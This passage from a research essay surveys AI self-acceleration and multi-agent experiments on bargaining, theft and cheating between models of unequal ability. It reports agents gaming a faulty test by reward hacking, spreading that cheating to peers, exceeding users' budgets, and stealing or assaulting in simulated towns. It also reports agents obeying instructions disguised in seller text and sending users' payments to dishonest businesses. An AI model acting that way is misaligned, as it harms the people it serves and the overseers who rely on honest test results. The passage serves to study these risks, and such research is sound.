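When r is above 1, 2^r is more than 2, so each doubling of effort takes less time than the one before. The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months and assumes, for simplicity, that research speeds up only at the end of each stage.

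| r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall, but a great deal could happen first. If r is 0.5, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

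Assadi calls the existing estimates of r extremely noisy. The lowest estimate, which he considers the most reliable, comes from computer chess, where researchers could count actual improvements to a program called Stockfish. In other areas with good measurements, such as soybean yields, r is usually below 1, although estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that r for AI has been above 1 in recent years.

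Even so, he puts the chance of an explosion in AI software at only 5 to 10 percent. Past progress relied on more chips and data as well as more research. In an explosion, the chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data, which they can do for chess but not for geography. His figures imply that even if r has been above 1 until now, the lack of new chips and data would prevent an explosion 80 to 90 percent of the time. His estimate therefore depends heavily on an argument that is plausible but untested.

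### What METR found at Anthropic

Assadi published those odds at the start of 2026, before the best evidence on AI doing AI research appeared. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October. A small team examined performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. On those figures, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help.

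The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. That drop may mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, which is how a lag turns into a wide gap, or it may just reflect noisy data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

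Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR did not find any obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But Epoch tested whether AI could take over its staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

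None of this measures r. METR studied a company where people still direct much of the research and the supply of chips keeps growing, while r matters most when AIs do all the research with a fixed supply of chips. So Assadi's main argument still holds, but his 5 to 10 percent looks low now that AI is speeding up its own development. The acceleration affects the gradient even without an explosion. If the frontier moved at 28 points a year instead of 14, an open-weight model four months behind would trail by about 9 points instead of 5.

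### The missing human rungs

So far, machines occupy every level of the capability range. Today's population therefore has the distribution that looked most dangerous for humans earlier in this report, in which machines vary smoothly in capability but are visibly distinct from humans. Uploads and augmented humans could blur that distinction, but they hardly exist.

In 1993, Vinge expected amplified human intelligence to become superhuman before AI did. He thought amplifying it was very likely much easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a brain link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. In 2024, Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second. By September 2025, the company had implanted its device in 12 people. These implants restore lost abilities,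 but they don't make anyone more capable than a healthy person with a keyboard.

Parents can also try to have cleverer children. In 2025 American companies such as Herasight were selling intelligence predictions for IVF embryos, so that parents could choose which embryo to implant. The likely gain is a few IQ points, and a child born in 2026 will not turn 18 until 2044.

Uploading has progressed further than most people realise, but only for very small brains. In October 2024 a collaboration published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 another group published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a simulation based on the fly map steering a virtual fly. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring map leaves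 out much of what determines how each neuron behaves. AI could greatly speed up this work, but uploads that arrived after AIs had pulled far ahead would start near the bottom of the range.

Assadi asked why humans can't always improve enough to stay useful if AIs can. Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, whereas evolution did not design the brain for updates, and uploading a person does not change that. He admitted that AI developers have so far mostly made their systems bigger and more confusing. If that continues, an AI may be nearly as hard to upgrade as an upload. But its developer can still train a replacement from scratch, which is not an option for a person who wants to remain the same person.

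Even if enhancement worked, it might not help people who went without it. An informal reviewer of Vinge's essay worried that amplifying individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously, writing that humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one developed from a human mind. The reviewer's worry is a version of the predatory answer, with augmented humans as the intermediate agents.

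Enhanced humans might still help protect unenhanced ones. The first people to buy enhancement would probably be rich, and agents most fear being expropriated next when they own a lot and would gain little from taking others' property. An augmented landowner would also have trouble supporting a rule that humans can't own land, unless she trusted the machines to count her as one of them. She would have some reason to doubt that, since the Cherokee adopted white Georgia's racial distinction and lost their land anyway.

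An augmented woman's ties to ordinary people may fade as she changes. Vinge imagined a mind that has grown for thousands of years and asked "what fellow-feeling can it have" with its earlier self. A woman who augments herself at forty still has unaugmented parents, friends and perhaps children, but her great-grandchildren, augmented from birth, might know no unaugmented people.

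## Experiments with AI agents of unequal ability

Nobody can yet observe how augmented humans would treat ordinary ones, but researchers have had stronger and weaker AI models bargain with and, in some simulations, rob each other. Most of these experiments are about bargaining, where the stronger side gets a better price but takes nothing by force.

### Who gets the better price

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and bargained without consulting the employee it represented. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees honored the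 deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with the weaker model did worse. Anthropic used 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets to estimate that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is 12 or 13 percent of the mean price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

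People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both sets of deals, 17 preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Participants may not have examined the deals closely, though, since half the items sold for $12 or less.

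Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, with five different budgets, which calls for 20,250 negotiations. To measure how much weaker models lost, they used 39 cases in which all the pairings being compared had reached a deal. When the buyer was DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, three weaker models sold for 9.5 percent less on average than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. The worst of them, GPT-3.5, sold for 14 percent less. As buyers, the weaker models overpaid by only 1 or 2 percent. Nobody owned the products, so the study could not test whether the losing side would notice its losses.

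Zhu and colleagues also ran a tournament among six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, and the larger models got better prices in both roles. Of the bargaining studies, this one comes closest to testing a capability gradient. But the models met only in pairs, so the mid-sized models could not defend the weakest or join in taking from it.

Greater ability doesn't always produce better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information but did not reliably profit from it, and the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers.

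How much an agent gives up sometimes depends far more on its own character than on the skill of the agent asking. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games among 15 agents. In each game, one agent asked for money, and the other held $100 with instructions to keep as much as it could. Which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount transferred, while which agent asked explained only 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent.

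The holders that lost least usually refused the first request, and training could create or remove this habit. One model gave away 12 percent of its money before training on persuasive dialogues and 84 percent afterwards. Another went from giving away 95 percent to 1 percent after learning to imitate two holders that never lost. The weakest player in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment could likewise have protected itself by refusing a two-player alliance. So even a weak agent can protect itself from persuasion by refusing, but this doesn't protect it from an agent that can take its money without its consent.

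### From a bad bargain to a lost estate

Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 when she could have had $65 has made a bad bargain, but she was free to keep the bicycle and presumably preferred the $38. A robber gives her no choice and may leave her with nothing.

The protective mechanisms work against robbery but do little about bad bargains. A strong agent can win a bargain without agreeing with others on a victim, so it doesn't need a dividing line. Winning a bargain also sets no precedent that would make other owners fear for their property.

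Bad bargains could still cost an owner most of her estate. Suppose her property yields 5 percent a year, she spends 4 percent of its value, and her agent loses 12 percent of the value of whatever it trades, roughly as Haiku did. The outcome depends on how much she trades:

| Share of the estate traded each year | Change in the estate's value each year | Value after 50 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
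| None | +1% | 164 |
| 5% | +0.4% | 122 |
| 20% | −1.4% | 49 |
| All of it | −11% | Less than 1 |

Her estate holds its value if she trades about 8 percent of it a year. In 2100, humans who hold land and collect rent could survive a very long run of bad bargains, while those whose agents constantly rearrange their investments could lose nearly everything without anybody breaking a law. A loss of 12 percent is probably too high an estimate for shares, which have a public price, but it may be too low for unusual assets if the gap in ability is much wider than the one between Opus and Haiku.

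Intermediate agents could help the weak by working for them. An employee with Haiku could have matched her colleagues by switching to Opus, and a human in 2100 might hire a B machine to bargain with C. But the human would first have to notice that she was losing, and she would need a B machine that C could not bribe. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people can differ in both the number and quality of their agents, so one excellent negotiator might not be enough against a firm with thousands of agents.

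Owners can also help their agents. Across seven negotiation games, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents earned 13.7 percent more on average when their users took part. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference. Human advice will probably help less when the agent is far more able than the human.

Some of the losses in these experiments are closer to theft. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses advertised with false awards, invented scares about their rivals, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business, whereas Claude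 Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the tricks. A customer whose agent obeys a forged instruction has not meaningfully consented to the payment. Weak agents can also spend money their owners never authorised. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the smaller of two Qwen models exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases.

Even models that were hard to cheat did not shop carefully. Bansal and colleagues found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A mediocre seller that answers quickly could therefore beat a better one. The customers were simulated, so this study also could not test whether people would notice their losses.

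### Simulated societies with theft

In an early simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine GPT-3.5 agents land and food and let them farm, trade or rob each other. The victim of a robbery could resist, or could submit to the robber in return for protection. In all four basic runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler.

The rules of the game made this outcome very likely. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its own subjects along, so the number of independent agents could never rise. After eight submissions, only one was left. Subjects also could not refuse when their ruler robbed them.

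Dai and colleagues kept the agents' strengths close together so that no agent would dominate too early. An agent two standard deviations stronger than average would beat an average one only about 60 percent of the time. The agents lost their independence despite being nearly equal in strength, but they might have kept it if they had been able to leave a bad protector.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, built a simulated town whose ten residents could steal, punch, burn down buildings, and vote to redistribute money or remove a member. The town's rules forbade theft and violence, but the software allowed both. They ran the town for 15 days with each of four models and once with a mixture:

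| Residents | Survivors out of 10 | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Very high |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Very high |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Medium |

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while a third Gemini agent committed only three. Most of the crimes were assaults, and just 24 were thefts. Crimes fell from 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4 percent in the mixed town, so an agent's behavior evidently depends on which other agents are around it. However, Akkil and colleagues chose four cheap models from different companies and did not rank them by strength, so the agents in the mixed town differed in character more than in ability. The figures also come from a single run of each town.

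Under the predatory answer, strong agents would buy allies, but agents in these experiments rarely managed to. In the Grok town alone, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, only two vote trades went through, and nobody completed a bribe. More capable agents might find it easier to keep or enforce such promises.

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that agents generally choose to communicate with stronger models, though giving weaker models more prominent roles could reverse this. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models defer to stronger ones even without status labels, while equally able models defer only when a label gives one of them higher status. These findings fit the claim that intermediate agents will side with the strong,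 but deferring to a stronger agent is very different from helping it expropriate a weaker one.

Another experiment tested whether agents want to live under enforced rules. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Agents running on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length chose the group without it and exploited the others. If stronger agents generally behave like the reasoning models, Hanson and Grace are wrong to expect them to value a common law, but one game with a few models is weak evidence that they do.

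None of these simulations varies the number of intermediate agents while keeping the weakest and strongest the same. Dai and colleagues changed the agents' traits and the size of the population but drew each agent's strength at random. Akkil and colleagues leave changes in the town's size and make-up to future work.

### How one cheat leads to others

Filan's worry that a first theft would set off more thefts is easier to test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents, writing down each one's design and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were told not to rig their code to pass and to report an impossible task.

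When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents could look at a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had passed as acceptable, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. But agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones, which fits Fazal's warning about small conquests that other countries accept.

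Vaid then planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The overall share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent.

Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record marked it as accepted. If thefts spread in the same way, the A and B machines would have to object to the first theft before C's possession of the stolen property seemed normal.

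The norm also recovered by the second problem, when all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In another experiment, however, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70 percent versus 32 percent). This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

All the networks consisted of a single OpenAI model, so they cannot show how cheating would spread among agents of mixed ability. Models can differ greatly in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Enough agents like that might stop a chain reaction of cheating, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

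Copying a cheat also differs from copying a theft. An agent that copies a cheat takes nothing from a teammate and learns how to pass a test that it could not pass honestly. A thief has to take something from an owner who may fight back, and has reason to worry about becoming the next victim. Vaid's agents had no property to lose, so the experiments make a chain reaction of thefts more plausible but did not test whether the fear of being next would stop it.

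### An experiment that would test the gradient

A direct test would hold total power and wealth fixed and change the number of grades between the weakest and the strongest. For example, researchers could arrange 30 agents with powers from 1 to 10 in three ways:

| Number of grades | Agents in each grade | Power gap between neighbouring grades | Total power | Share of power held by the top grade |
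|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 165 | 91% |
| 3 | 10 | 4.5 | 165 | 61% |
| 6 | 5 | 1.8 | 165 | 30% |

In every population, three agents from the weakest grade would own a fifth of all wealth and produce nothing, like the human rentiers of 2100. The others would work, trade and talk in private, and any of them could propose seizing the property of any group. A seizure would succeed if the agents who joined it held more than half of all power, and they would share what they took. The researchers should keep the number of rounds secret so that the agents never know which is the last.

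In half of the runs, the three rentiers would carry a visible label. The researchers would measure how much the rentiers lost, counting seizures separately from bad bargains. If losses shrink as the number of grades rises, that would support the protective answer, while growing losses would support the predatory one. If losses shrink without the label but return with it, the lack of a dividing line probably protected the rentiers. The order of events would show whether agents in the middle rob the rentiers after losing property themselves.

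As the last column of the table shows, adding grades also takes power away from the strongest agents, so the rentiers might be safer with six grades only because those agents no longer have a majority. A second version should therefore give all 30 agents equal power and vary only their ability. If a gradient protected the rentiers in that version, the protection would come from the agents' choices.

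The six grades could be six sizes of one model family, like those in Zhu and colleagues' tournament. Using a single family would limit the differences in character that were so large in Akkil and colleagues' towns. The models would also have to be ones that sometimes steal in a game, since models that never steal would make every population look safe.

Three populations, two label conditions and two versions of power make 12 combinations. Running each one 50 times would take 18,000 agents, slightly fewer than Vaid used. In some of the runs, stronger newcomers should arrive every few rounds, so that even the agents at the top risk being expropriated later.
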